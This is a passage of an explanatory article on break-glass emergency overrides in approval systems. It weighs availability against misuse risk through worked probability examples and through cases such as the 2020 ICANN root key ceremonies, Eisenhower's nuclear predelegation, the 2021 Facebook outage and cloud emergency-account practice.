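# Break-glass emergency overrides in multi-party approval systems

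## What is a break-glass override, and why do approval systems have one?

A break-glass override is one use of an emergency route around a rule that normally requires several people to approve a dangerous action. Suppose a payments company requires any three of five named engineers to approve each change to its live database. At three in the morning, a faulty update stops all payments. The engineer on duty has already written the command that would fix it, but only two of the five approvers answer their phones. One is on a long flight, and the other two are asleep with their phones off. The rule is working as the company intended, but it is blocking the fix, and the company loses money every minute.

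The quorum is the minimum number of approvers who must agree. Under m-of-n approval, any m of n named people make a quorum, here 3 of 5. The normal path is the usual route to the action, with the full quorum and all the checks. Many organisations also build an emergency path in advance, which lets the action go ahead without the full quorum or without some of the checks. It may accept a reduced quorum, such as the two engineers who answered, or let one person act alone.

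*Design for Least Privilege*, by the Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, explains that the name comes from the fire alarm behind glass. Anyone can break the glass, but they can't do it quietly or put it back afterwards, so they have a reason to leave it alone when there is no fire. *Healthcare Fail-Open vs Fail-Closed* (2013) gives a similar example in emergency-exit doors, which open in an emergency but have consequences if used at any other time.

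Definitions differ over how much an override skips. Barrett and colleagues mean a mechanism that entirely bypasses the authorization system (the part that decides who may do what). *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) defines it more loosely, as users overriding access decisions through controlled and accountable procedures. The looser definition is more useful because many emergency paths skip only one check.

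### The case for having one at all

With a quorum, a second person catches mistakes and discourages insiders from abusing their access. An attacker must also compromise at least one more person or get a harmful change past a reviewer. An emergency path removes some of this protection, so it needs a justification.

Approval systems have an override partly because a system without one can get stuck. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers, held an election with an online voting system called Helios. Three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and the system needed all three shares to produce a result. One trustee lost theirs. According to the association's statement, which Gutmann (2025) shared with a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, the loss was an honest mistake and left nobody able to recover the tally. No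 official could order an exception, because the cryptography enforced the quorum. In such a system, the only emergency path is one somebody built before the loss, such as a spare share in a safe.

Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association responded by moving to a 2-of-3 rule. The new rule tolerates one lost key, but it also lets two trustees collude to decrypt votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A break-glass override is meant to avoid that trade-off on ordinary days by keeping the strict rule in force and reserving a looser one for emergencies.

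The other part of the reason is that people work around controls that block their work. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) compares too little access to a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable. Schneier's *Laissez-Faire Access Control* quotes research which found that users who can't share files through the official system find other means, which rarely protect the files as well. The research covers only file sharing, but the same thing probably happens with approvals, since an engineer who has sat through an outage because a third signature was missing has a reason to keep a spare password.

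### Three situations and their remedies

An approval may not arrive in time because nobody can reach the approvers, the approval system is broken, or the approval process takes too long. A fix for one of these problems may not help with another, so it is a mistake to group them all as "emergencies", as people tend to do.

A clear example of unreachable approvers comes from the internet's root zone, the file at the top of the system that turns domain names into network addresses. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, holds a ceremony every quarter to produce the digital signatures that let computers check that file. It flies in outside experts from a pool of 14, each of whom holds physical keys to the equipment (The Register, 2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that these experts are spread around the world to reduce risk. This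 made the ceremony vulnerable to the travel restrictions of spring 2020, when some key holders withdrew and others could not get flights. At the end of March, a reader of *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* wondered whether three might still come. Kim Davies of IANA, the ICANN unit responsible for the ceremony, was not highly confident of reaching the normal quorum (Davies, 2020).

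IANA had drawn up a graduated set of options, which Kisteleki (2020) quoted in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*: the planned ceremony with a worldwide quorum, a different date with only the key holders based in the United States, or a disaster procedure with staff alone. ICANN took a course between these. Four key holders sent in their safe-deposit keys, staff used the keys on their behalf, and the four watched online, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. This maintained the number of key holders taking part but slightly reduced their independence, because staff handled the keys. The remote watching was meant to compensate for that. The designers of the facilities had allowed for work without the minimum number of key holders, but slides from IANA (2020) record that nobody had fixed the exact conditions for doing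 so.

The remedy for absent approvers is to make more approvers available through deputies, a rota across time zones, and remote approval, and to reduce the quorum only if those aren't enough. Our payments company might not have needed an emergency path if two more of its approvers had lived in Singapore.

None of that helps when the mechanism itself is broken. An earlier root ceremony ran into trouble because a safe malfunctioned, and key holders can't sign without the equipment locked inside. The software equivalent is a bad update that makes an authorization system refuse many legitimate users. As Barrett and colleagues point out, engineers then have to bypass the system to fix it. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* lists similar failures, including outages of the login system and of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as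 a code on a phone. At the payments company, all five approvers might be awake and willing, but the web page where they click "approve" runs on the database that needs fixing. Engineers call this a circular dependency. The remedy is a route that shares no parts with the broken one. Somebody has to test it regularly, because a fault in an unused route otherwise goes unnoticed until an emergency.

An override can be needed even when the approvers are present and the system works, because waiting for approval can cause harm. In New York State, regional exchanges let doctors look up records held by other providers, normally with the patient's consent. Under HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access FAQs* (2024), a doctor may override this requirement only when the patient needs immediate attention and trying to get consent would delay treatment and so raise the risk to life or health.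 The patient is the approver here, and a deputy doesn't help if finding one takes twenty minutes. The remedy is to settle beforehand who on the spot may decide and within what limits, and to review the decision later. The override is meant for cases where nobody had time to obtain an answer, so under HEALTHeLINK's *Break the Glass Training Guide* (2025), a doctor may not use it if the patient has already refused consent for that doctor's organisation.

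Real emergencies can combine these, and a single all-powerful account would handle every one of them. That makes the account attractive, but it is also a good reason to be suspicious of it, because the company then takes on the risk of the most drastic remedy even on nights when a phone call to Singapore would have been enough.

### Back doors, permanent exceptions and stop-only powers

A hidden back door also lets a person bypass the approval rule, but a break-glass override is known to the organisation. Its managers have agreed to the emergency path, its rules define who may use it, and each use leaves a record and preferably sets off an alarm. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for limiting what AI agents may change in computer systems, the emergency path has its own login, authorization and audit, every override raises an alert, and only human operators hold the credentials.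 An emergency route is a back door if the system's designers keep it secret from the people who review its security.

An override ends when the emergency does, whereas a permanent exception gives someone standing access, meaning permission that is always active. In practice, emergency accounts can have standing access too. Microsoft tells customers of Entra, its login service, to keep two or more emergency accounts for occasions when normal administrator accounts can't be used, and further Microsoft guidance gives those accounts permanent rights. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) criticizes that arrangement as fundamentally flawed. It proposes an emergency account that has no rights of its own and can only request temporary access, which several people must approve.

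Both positions make sense, for different situations. Requiring several approvals to use an emergency account protects it better against theft, but makes it useless if the approvers can't be reached or the approval system is down. Microsoft's accounts are meant for exactly that kind of lockout. They differ from ordinary standing access because people don't use them between emergencies, and somebody has to check this because the software can't guarantee it.

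A stop-only power is narrower than a full override because it lets the holder halt or freeze something, but not start or change anything. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes something close to it for automated traffic signals, building controls and electricity demand. Any resident may file a request to pause an automated policy or return it to an earlier state, and operators may switch only to fallback states they have validated in advance. The mildest interventions may begin before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. Stronger ones need a decision by a municipal controller or a civic board.

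It is usually reasonable to require fewer people to stop a process than to start it, because a mistaken stop tends to interrupt service for some hours, while a mistaken start can do almost any amount of damage. But where people depend on a process continuing, stopping it is itself dangerous and may need its own quorum. In 2020, for example, ICANN's board considered suspending the signing of the root zone, but kept that as a last resort because it risked widespread outages.

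### Allow first, check afterwards

Break-glass overrides rest on an idea that Dean Povey called optimistic security. In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) observed that security systems account for the risk of letting people in but rarely for the risk of keeping them out. In his example, an employee with a deadline comes in early and can't print a proposal because someone has changed the printer settings. The administrator can't be found. Nobody would normally let the employee edit the settings file, but in this situation it is the sensible thing to do.

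Povey sorted actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow, dangerous ones, which the rules forbid, and questionable ones, which may be proper but need rights the user does not normally have. A conventional, or pessimistic, system refuses both questionable and dangerous actions, while an optimistic system refuses only the dangerous ones and records the questionable ones for an administrator to review later. If an action was not justified, the administrator undoes it and may punish the user or withdraw the privilege. Zurko (1999), in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*, recounts a talk from the same year in which Povey gave the example of a hospital on a stormy night. The only bridge is down, the night staff cannot access the information they need, and the patient dies while the system keeps to its rules. Povey's point was that software could hardly have known about the bridge,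 because the facts that justify an exception often lie outside the computer.

In 2004, the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, which represented medical imaging trade associations in the United States, Europe and Japan, published *Break-Glass*. The paper describes a simple form of emergency access to medical devices and information systems for when an operator can't complete the normal login or the login isn't working properly. Povey addressed a different problem, in which an employee has logged in but lacks a permission. Later hospital work drew on both. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes a system that warns staff they have no authorization for a record but lets them continue in an emergency, on the understanding that they will have to justify it and face the consequences.

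### When later checking can replace approval

Reviewing an action afterwards is a poor substitute for approving it beforehand unless the system meets certain requirements. Bykova (2004), in *What Should a Good Security Model Be?*, lists five from Povey's work. Constrained entry points limit what the emergency path can reach. Accountability and auditability let a reviewer tell who acted and what they did. Recoverability means that someone can repair or compensate for the harm, and deterrents make users expect to be sanctioned for misuse.

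Povey's rules make the first condition explicit by requiring the system to authenticate every user and write enough to an append-only log (one that nobody can edit later) to reconstruct the action. An emergency password that six people share fails this test because the log then shows which account was used, but not who used it. The committee has a similar problem if the normal login is down, since proof of identity has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a signed register next to the safe that holds the password.

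For the second condition, Povey required that every permitted action have a compensating action, certified in advance, that returns the data to a valid state. His prototype for the Unix operating system could reverse changes to files, but it could not undo the disclosure of a file someone had read. This limitation affects health care, which Povey named as a promising setting, because hospital overrides are mostly used to read records. Disclosure can only be compensated for. Bykova's survey describes a proposal by the researcher Bob Blakley to do this with money, in which anyone opening a medical record first pays the patient a set sum, and only a doctor with a proper reason gets it back through the bill. For financial systems, Povey thought the risk of fraud outweighed the benefit of optimism. Bykova's more general test is that the risk of failure or the cost of recovery should be low compared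 with the harm of lacking the privilege when it matters.

The third condition depends on who the users are. A nurse who could lose their career has a reason to behave that a thief using the nurse's password does not. Someone at the 1999 workshop pointed out that the technique assumes a large population of benign, cooperating users, and the attendees debated at length whether it could be applied to hostile automated programs. Povey's model requires misuse to be rare and the people responsible to be within reach of punishment, but it doesn't require every user to be honest.

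The two engineers at the payments company would meet all three conditions if the command restores yesterday's settings. Their names are in the log, a colleague can undo the change in the morning, and both want to keep their jobs. If the command deletes the old backups to free disk space, nobody can undo it, and the company would do better to require the full quorum and keep calling the two approvers who are asleep.

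## What does a quorum lose when an emergency path is added?

An emergency path weakens a quorum even if nobody has used it, because an attacker could. Working out what the quorum loses starts with a list of every group that can authorise the action, which cryptographers call the access structure. *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a function that takes any set of people and returns true if they can use the resource together and false otherwise. Adding someone to a group that already qualifies never disqualifies it, so the list only needs the groups that would stop qualifying if they lost any member.

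The payments company's 3-of-5 rule has ten such groups, one for each way of choosing three engineers from five. Suppose the company puts an emergency password in a safe, and anyone with the password can change the live database alone. This adds an eleventh group to the access structure, consisting of just that password. An attacker only has to break the weakest group, and can now get in without compromising any of the five approvers.

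In theory, then, an emergency path can never make the quorum harder to attack, however well the company guards it. In practice, it may be an improvement if it replaces a secret spare password kept by an engineer, because that engineer is already an eleventh group missing from the list.

In return, the company gets availability. Zhang and colleagues describe an "always / never" requirement that a system should always grant access to people with valid authority and never to anyone else. Each group added to the list makes the "always" part easier to meet and the "never" part harder. The same calculation gives both availability, the chance that everyone in at least one group is reachable, and risk, the chance that an attacker controls everyone in at least one group.

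### The payments company in numbers

Suppose that each of the five approvers is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The quorum forms if three, four or five of them answer:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 7.3%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 32.8%
- all five: 0.9⁵ = 59.0%

The total is 99.1%. At three in the morning, the probability for each approver might be only 0.6, which would lower the total to 68.3%. Nearly one night-time emergency in three would then lack a quorum.

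Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of compromising any given approver, by theft, bribery or deception. The chance of compromising exactly three of the five is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², and the chance of compromising four or five adds almost nothing. The total is about 0.0078% a year, or once in roughly 13,000 years. The risk is this low because the attacker has to succeed three times, and the chance of each success is small.

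That multiplication doesn't apply to an emergency credential with a 1% yearly risk of compromise. The chance that either the quorum or the credential is compromised in a year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.999922), or about 1.01%, which is about 130 times the risk of the quorum alone. Splitting the password between two people would reduce the risk considerably if the halves were really independent.

The company could instead let any two of three other people act in an emergency. If each has a 2% risk of being compromised, the probability that at least two are compromised is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.118%. Adding the quorum's own risk gives 0.126%, about 16 times the risk without an emergency path.

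The benefit of the emergency path depends on who the three people in the emergency group are. If they are new people, either the quorum or the emergency group forms 88.8% of the time on a bad night. If the company picks them from the existing five, the figure is 75.2%, because the people missing from the quorum are also missing from the emergency group. The risk is still about 16 times the original, so the company accepts nearly the same risk for a much smaller gain in availability.

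A delay can also limit the damage. Suppose the single credential takes effect only after 24 hours, and three watchers receive an alert as soon as someone uses it. Each notices in time with probability 0.8, and any one can cancel the request. All three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. A thief therefore succeeds with probability 1% × 0.8%, or 0.008% a year, which roughly doubles the original risk. The delay makes the credential useless in an emergency that lasts an hour, but it suits slow emergencies, such as a lost key or the death of an approver. Each watcher also has a veto, so an attacker who controls one watcher can block a genuine request.

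| Arrangement | Chance of approval within the hour on a bad night (0.6 each) | Yearly risk | Multiple of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 alone | 68.3% | 0.0078% | 1 |
| 3 of 5, or one emergency credential | Nearly 100% if the engineer on duty can get it | 1.01% | 130 |
| 3 of 5, or any 2 of the same 5 | 91.3% | 0.38% | 50 |
| 3 of 5, or 2 of 3 other people | 88.8% | 0.13% | 16 |
| 3 of 7 (two deputies join the five) | 90.4% | 0.026% | 3.4 |
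| 3 of 5, or one credential after 24 hours with three watchers | 68.3% | 0.016% | 2 |

In the row with the deputies, adding two approvers under the ordinary rule improves availability almost as much as letting any two of the five act, with about a fifteenth of the risk. This supports adding deputies before reducing the quorum.

### When failures come together

All these figures assume that approvers are compromised independently, which is rarely true in practice. They may use the same model of laptop and the same login system, so one malicious update could compromise all five. If a shared event like this has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the quorum's risk rises from 0.0078% to about 0.108%. That is nearly fourteen times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared event.

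Adding the single emergency credential to this weaker quorum multiplies the risk by about 10 instead of 130. The credential still adds almost one percentage point of risk, and the ratio is smaller only because the quorum itself was riskier than it looked.

A single event can also cut off all the approvers at once. If the chance of this is 5%, a quorum that would otherwise form 99.1% of the time forms only 94.2% of the time. Deputies don't help much unless the event doesn't affect them. This is the strongest argument for a separate emergency path, provided that the path doesn't depend on whatever has failed.

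The risk rises most for the delayed credential. Suppose that in 10% of thefts the alert reaches nobody, perhaps because the thief can also switch alerts off. The chance that all three watchers miss the theft rises from 0.8% to 10.7%, and the total risk rises from twice the quorum's to about 15 times the quorum's. Three watchers who read the same channel don't provide much more protection than one, so the company has to protect the alerts about as carefully as the credential.

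### Weighing delay against misuse

An emergency path is worth adding if the delay it prevents costs more, in expectation, than the misuse it adds:

emergencies per year × chance that no quorum forms in time × cost of each delay > added yearly chance of misuse × cost of misuse

Suppose the company has four night-time emergencies a year and loses $50,000 each time it can't gather a quorum. If each approver has a 0.6 chance of being reachable, the expected loss is 4 × 0.317 × $50,000, or about $63,500 a year. The single credential would prevent nearly all of that loss but add a 1% yearly chance of misuse. The expected losses with and without the credential are about equal if misuse would cost $6.35 million. If a thief with control of the live database could do more damage than that, which seems likely at a payments company, the credential isn't worth having.

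The answer also depends on how often the normal path fails. Once two deputies have joined, the quorum fails on only 9.6% of bad nights, and the expected loss from delay falls to about $19,000. The credential would then make sense only if misuse cost less than $1.9 million.

These inputs are guesses, and the yearly chance of misuse is usually the least reliable. That chance should include mistakes as well as theft, since a tired engineer acting alone has no colleague to catch a typing error. The calculation still shows which guess the decision depends on.

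Irreversible harm changes the calculation. Misuse that can be undone may take perhaps an afternoon to notice and put right, but misuse that can't be undone causes the whole loss. If that loss would finish the company, an average over many years is the wrong measure, because there would be no later years in which to recover. A 1% yearly risk becomes a 26% risk over thirty years, compared with about 0.2% for the quorum alone. In such cases it is better to set a ceiling on the probability of misuse first, then compare losses only among the arrangements that stay below it.

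Delay can also have irreversible consequences, as it did for Povey's patient on the stormy night, so refusing the override is not automatically the cautious choice.

### Proving that an approver is missing

Some systems try to avoid the permanent drawback of a smaller group by allowing one only when an approver is really gone. Zhang and colleagues designed such a system for cryptocurrency, where a lost key can freeze money for good. They cite estimates that thieves had taken more than 980,000 bitcoins from exchanges, while about 4 million had become inaccessible because people lost their keys.

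Alice, Bob and Carol, who own a fund jointly and must all sign to spend it, face the same choice as the Helios trustees. If an attacker has a 2% chance each year of getting each person's key, the attacker is about 148 times as likely to get enough keys under a permanent 2-of-3 rule as under the 3-of-3 rule. The design keeps the 3-of-3 rule until somebody produces a "Paralysis Proof", evidence that an owner is unavailable.

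It is easy to prove that Alice is present, since she can sign a new message. Her absence is harder to prove, because Bob and Carol could cut off her internet connection and then declare her missing. The design therefore relies on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and that is very hard to censor. It also uses an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program which the computer's owner can't read or alter. The procedure has four steps:

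1. Bob tells the enclave that Alice has gone. It signs two transactions and gives him both.
2. Bob publishes the transaction that creates a "life signal", a trivial sum of bitcoin that Alice can spend at once with her own key.
3. Alice has a fixed time to spend it, which in the authors' example is 144 blocks of the ledger, or about a day. If she does, she cancels her removal.
4. If she doesn't, Bob publishes the other transaction. It spends the life signal and moves the fund to an account that he and Carol control together.

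The last step fails if Alice has replied, because it needs the coin she spent by replying. The ledger does the timing, so Bob can't speed up the clock. The enclave would be unreliable for timing because it has no trusted clock, and its owner can interfere with its messages or return it to an earlier state. As long as the ledger and the enclave are secure, Bob and Carol can't remove Alice if she replies.

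Zhang and colleagues also found that the usual way of reducing a quorum can take away a veto. Suppose that any majority of four people may act, and one of them disappears. A majority of four is three, so each of the remaining three has a veto. If the rule changes to a majority of those three, two of them can act without the third. Zhang and colleagues require that a reduction never take such a veto from anyone who is still present, which in this case means leaving the rule unchanged.

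At the payments company, the paper's condition would let the two engineers who answered act together, but neither could act alone. The company would first have to show that the other three were unavailable, and a day-long challenge is too slow for an emergency at three in the morning. An unanswered challenge also shows only that someone didn't reply, so a key holder who spends two days in hospital looks the same as one who has died. The paper's model assumes that anyone who goes missing stays missing.

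### Breaking encryption once, with a trace

*Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) addresses a similar problem with files. A user stores encrypted documents with a cloud company and then loses the key. Giving friends a spare key would let the user regain access, but the friends and the company could then work together to read everything secretly. Scafuro wanted an emergency path that works at most once for each file and always leaves evidence.

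The user locks the key inside a small hardware device, called a token, and sends it to the cloud company. When someone asks for emergency access, the company sends an alert to an address the user registered beforehand. A user who still has their secrets can refuse the request. If nobody answers in time, the company treats the silence as permission, and it must be able to prove to others that nobody answered. It then gives the token the encrypted file. The token decrypts the file without revealing the contents to the company, encrypts the result with a new key chosen by the person who asked, and marks the stored copy as broken.

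The token doesn't check whether the permission is genuine, so a dishonest company can use it to read a file without asking anyone. But the token works only on requests that carry the company's digital signature, and that signature goes into the marked copy. The next time the user opens the file, they find proof of the break and can show it to a court or to other customers.

The company might try to hide this by returning an older, unmarked copy. To prevent that, the token has to re-encrypt every file at regular intervals with the current time inside it, so an out-of-date copy is a sign of cheating. This constant work is one reason Scafuro calls the construction "admittedly impractical" and presents it to show that such a scheme is possible.

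Zhang and colleagues' design stops a false claim before any money moves. Scafuro's scheme lets a dishonest company succeed and relies on the fear of exposure to deter it, which is weaker protection because nobody can make a secret private again. Scafuro therefore recommends it only for companies with a reputation to lose. Even with the signature, a thief who asks for a file while its owner is away and not reading messages could receive it with valid permission. A longer wait makes this less likely, but the owner must also wait longer after losing a key.

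### The internet's root key in 2020

The ceremonies that protect the internet's root zone had two emergencies in three months, and the decision rule leads to a different decision in each. *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity* (Davies, 2020) describes the normal arrangement. The key is stored in a tamper-proof device that works only when three of seven smart cards are present, each belonging to a different outside expert. The device is in one safe and the cards are in another. Two named people must open the room that holds the safes, and somebody off-site controls entry to the larger room around it. Staff can hold the ceremony at a site in California or one in Virginia.

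On 11 February 2020, the day before a root KSK ceremony in California, a safe failed to open while staff were replacing the locks. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and triggered the safe's anti-burglary defences. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that the ceremony took place four days late, and that one worry was that the work might not finish before the experts had to fly home.

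Drilling is a good emergency path by the standards of the payments example because it is slow and noisy, and it opens the safe without reducing the number of experts needed to use the key. Waiting also did little harm, because it was still February and the ceremony was to produce signatures for April to June. If the locksmith had failed, ICANN had a complete replica of the facility in Virginia. It had no reason to accept a smaller quorum and kept the existing one.

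The pandemic was harder because travel restrictions affected all seven experts at once. If each had been independently reachable with probability 0.9, at least three would have been available 99.98% of the time. Davies called the experts' dispersal, which was meant to make collusion hard, "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such an event.

ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) give the deadlines and decision-makers for its graduated options. The IANA vice-president could abandon the normal ceremony if confidence in the date was too low. ICANN's president could abandon the version with only American experts if it couldn't be held by 8 May. The Virginia site had only three American experts, so one illness would have ended that plan. If staff near Los Angeles hadn't held a ceremony by 19 June, only the board could decide to stop signing the root zone.

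The dates follow from how much harm a delay would have caused. A delay in April would have caused almost none, but without new signatures the security checks would have begun to fail in July, with widespread outages. When harm would begin this suddenly, it makes sense to wait while waiting does little damage and to switch to a riskier route before the deadline. ICANN nevertheless chose the staff-run ceremony and kept the original date of 23 April, because the emergency path might also have become unavailable if staff fell ill or the authorities closed the building.

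The four staff members who stood in for absent experts kept the count above three, but they all worked for the same organisation. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) normally requires the three card holders to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its IANA affiliate or Verisign, an American internet company.

In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a mailing-list discussion, Sergey Myasoedov argued that the outside experts were the only source of confidence and that using the key without them was bad for trust. Davies answered that anyone could watch the proceedings and that an outside firm audited them. Both had a point, but people watching on camera can only object to what they see, whereas the outside experts could withhold a card.

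ICANN also made nine months' worth of signatures in one sitting, instead of three months' worth, so it had to use the emergency path only once that year. But staff then had to guard the unused signatures until each batch was due.

The decision rule also weighs the harm from misuse. The root key's designers worried mainly about secret access, because they can replace the key if they detect an intrusion, but replacement is slow. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) set out a plan to publish a new key in January 2025 and give computers around the world nearly two years to start trusting it. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, records that the switch happened on schedule on 11 October 2026, with reports of problems on some systems. An emergency replacement would have to be faster and would probably break more. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover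 Plan* accordingly ranks a lost or compromised key as a high-level incident, and a late ceremony or missing card holders as medium.

In *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, Davies also discusses a standby key that could take over in a disaster, which he says would have to be somewhere else to avoid "fate sharing" with the main key. A second site raises the access-structure problem again. If it has weaker protection, it becomes the easiest target, and if it depends on the same experts and flights, it fails at the same time as the first.

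### When the president can't be reached

Nuclear weapons are an extreme test of the rule, because delay and misuse could both be catastrophic and irreversible. In the United States of the 1950s, the normal path was already a quorum of one, the president. President Eisenhower worried about an attack coming when nobody could reach him. In May 1957 he authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, and he approved detailed instructions in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) names the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands among those who received this power.

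Each commander was a separate group of one in the access structure, so their risks added up instead of multiplying. If there were seven commanders, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of acting on a false alarm, the combined risk would be about 0.7% a year. If two had to agree, it would be about 0.002%, but only if their errors were independent, and the same false radar signal could easily mislead both. Two commanders might also have been unable to reach each other during an attack, which was the problem the arrangement was meant to solve.

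Eisenhower limited the power mainly by restricting what it covered. A National Security Archive account of later declassified papers shows that the limits grew tighter as the stakes rose:

- Commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to launch missiles. Eisenhower thought that their use far from civilians was "a very much less serious matter".
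- If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president that was compatible with the survival of the command. If that failed, or if only immediate action could avert a catastrophic defeat, the commander could strike the attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.
- If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and the president was out of reach, the head of the Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on the Soviet Union.

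The instructions also expired once someone could contact the president or a lawful successor. Eisenhower didn't want commanders to pass the power down to subordinates without his specific approval, and remarked in 1958 that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". A 1957 draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, published by The President and the Bomb, limited any use to military targets and to weapons of the necessary size and number, and required an immediate report to the president.

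The weakest part was the test for an emergency. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, large parts of which are still secret, contains the orders that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, gave to the Atlantic commander. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all, and could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible. Silence served as evidence, much as it does in the two cryptographic designs. But the commander alone judged the silence, no one had a fixed period in which to object, and a technical failure could look the same as a destroyed capital.

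Later review offered little protection either. Povey's optimistic systems need someone to repair the damage and punish misuse, and after a nuclear exchange there might be nobody to do so. The arrangement was also secret. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that they had shown them to no one else. Secrecy reduced the chance of a leak to allies who might have objected, but it also gave up some deterrence, because an enemy planning to kill the president first would be less tempted if it knew that others could still retaliate.

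The decision rule supports advance authority most strongly for air defence. A bomber would arrive within hours or minutes, and the weapon used against it would explode over the sea or high in the air, although even there a mistake could have started a war. The case for advance authority to attack the Soviet Union depends much more on whether American forces could survive the first strike. If they couldn't, waiting for the president might have left the United States unable to respond. If enough of them could, taking a few hours to find a successor would have done far less harm than a mistaken launch.

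## How do cloud operators build emergency access that works during an outage?

The calculations so far assume that the emergency path works when needed. This is hard to ensure in large computer systems, because the tools for repairing a failure often run on the equipment that has failed. Cloud operators, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet, have published detailed designs for emergency access. Those described below come mainly from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google. Some are for the operators' own engineers, and others are advice to customers, who can lock themselves out of the systems they rent.

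### The Facebook outage of October 2021

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down around the world on 4 October 2021. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) puts the outage at about six hours. Facebook (2021) published its own account the next day.

The outage began during routine maintenance on the backbone, the private network that connects the company's data centres. Someone issued a command to measure the backbone's available capacity, and it disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug.

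A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook runs its own servers for turning its domain names into network addresses. If one of these servers loses contact with the data centres, it stops advertising its location to the internet, because the loss suggests a fault in its connection. This time all the servers lost contact at once and stopped advertising their locations, so nobody outside could find them even though they were still running.

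The engineers' repair work faced a circular dependency. They normally reached the data centres over the network that was down, and many of their diagnostic tools needed the address servers that had just become unreachable. Facebook also had out-of-band access, a separate connection for use when the main one fails, but that was down too, and the company didn't explain why. The engineers had to go to the buildings in person. This worked because it depended on neither network, but it was slow because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access.

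Santosh Janardhan, the vice-president who wrote the account, thought the physical security was worth the delay because it protects the company every day and such outages should be rare. The decision rule from the payments example somewhat supports this view. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* cites an estimate that the outage cost the company about $60 million. If such an outage happens once in ten years and easier entry would halve the loss, it would save about $3 million a year. Weaker protection for every router could plausibly cost a company of Facebook's size more than that.

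But this argument applies only to the locks, since losing the out-of-band connection along with the main one made nobody safer. Fred Cohen, a security researcher quoted in the same article, said that no single act should have consequences on this scale, and called the lack of fail-safes negligent.

### Who holds the credential

Keeping emergency credentials in a safe can also create a circular dependency. O'Reilly's *The Intersection of Security and Reliability* describes how Google's internal password manager failed in September 2012, after an email told thousands of employees that the wifi password on the staff buses had changed and too many of them looked up the new password at once. Restarting the service required a smart card kept in a safe, but the on-call engineer was in New York, which had no such safe. A colleague in Australia had access to one but couldn't open it because the combination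 was stored in the password manager.

Another colleague, in California, had memorised the combination of the safe there and took out a card, but the service still wouldn't start. The Australians drilled their safe open in an hour, but their cards didn't work either. It took the team another hour to realise that the card was in the reader the wrong way round.

AWS warns customers about the same problem. Every AWS account has a root user that can do anything in the account. AWS advises against storing the root password in a tool that depends on that account, because anyone who loses the password also loses access to the tool.

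Microsoft tells customers to keep the credentials for their Entra emergency accounts in separate fireproof safes that several administrators can open. In the standard setup, the accounts aren't assigned to individuals, so they remain usable if someone resigns or loses a phone. Microsoft also allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which makes people more accountable and lets them work remotely.

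AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* describes a similar choice between personal and shared credentials. Personal credentials give the company more passwords and tokens to manage. With a shared credential, someone has to check the password vault's log to find out who took the password.

A company can also split one credential between people. AWS's *Break glass access* describes a common process in which one trusted person can get the password and another can get the hardware token needed for the second login step. This creates a quorum of two without any approval software.

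When one person holds the password and another holds the token, access is secure but unreliable. On the payments company's bad night, when each person answers with probability 0.6, both answer only 36% of the time. AWS mentions companies that give the password to one group of administrators and the token to another. With three people in each group, at least one person from each answers 87.6% of the time. Larger groups also give an attacker more people to target. If each person has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an attacker gets both the password and the token rises from 0.04% to 0.35%, which is still about a third of the 1% assumed earlier for a credential that one person can use alone.

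The company has to divide control of password recovery in the same way. Someone who controls both the email inbox and the phone number registered for a root user could recover its password, so AWS recommends putting a different group in charge of each.

### How the holder signs in

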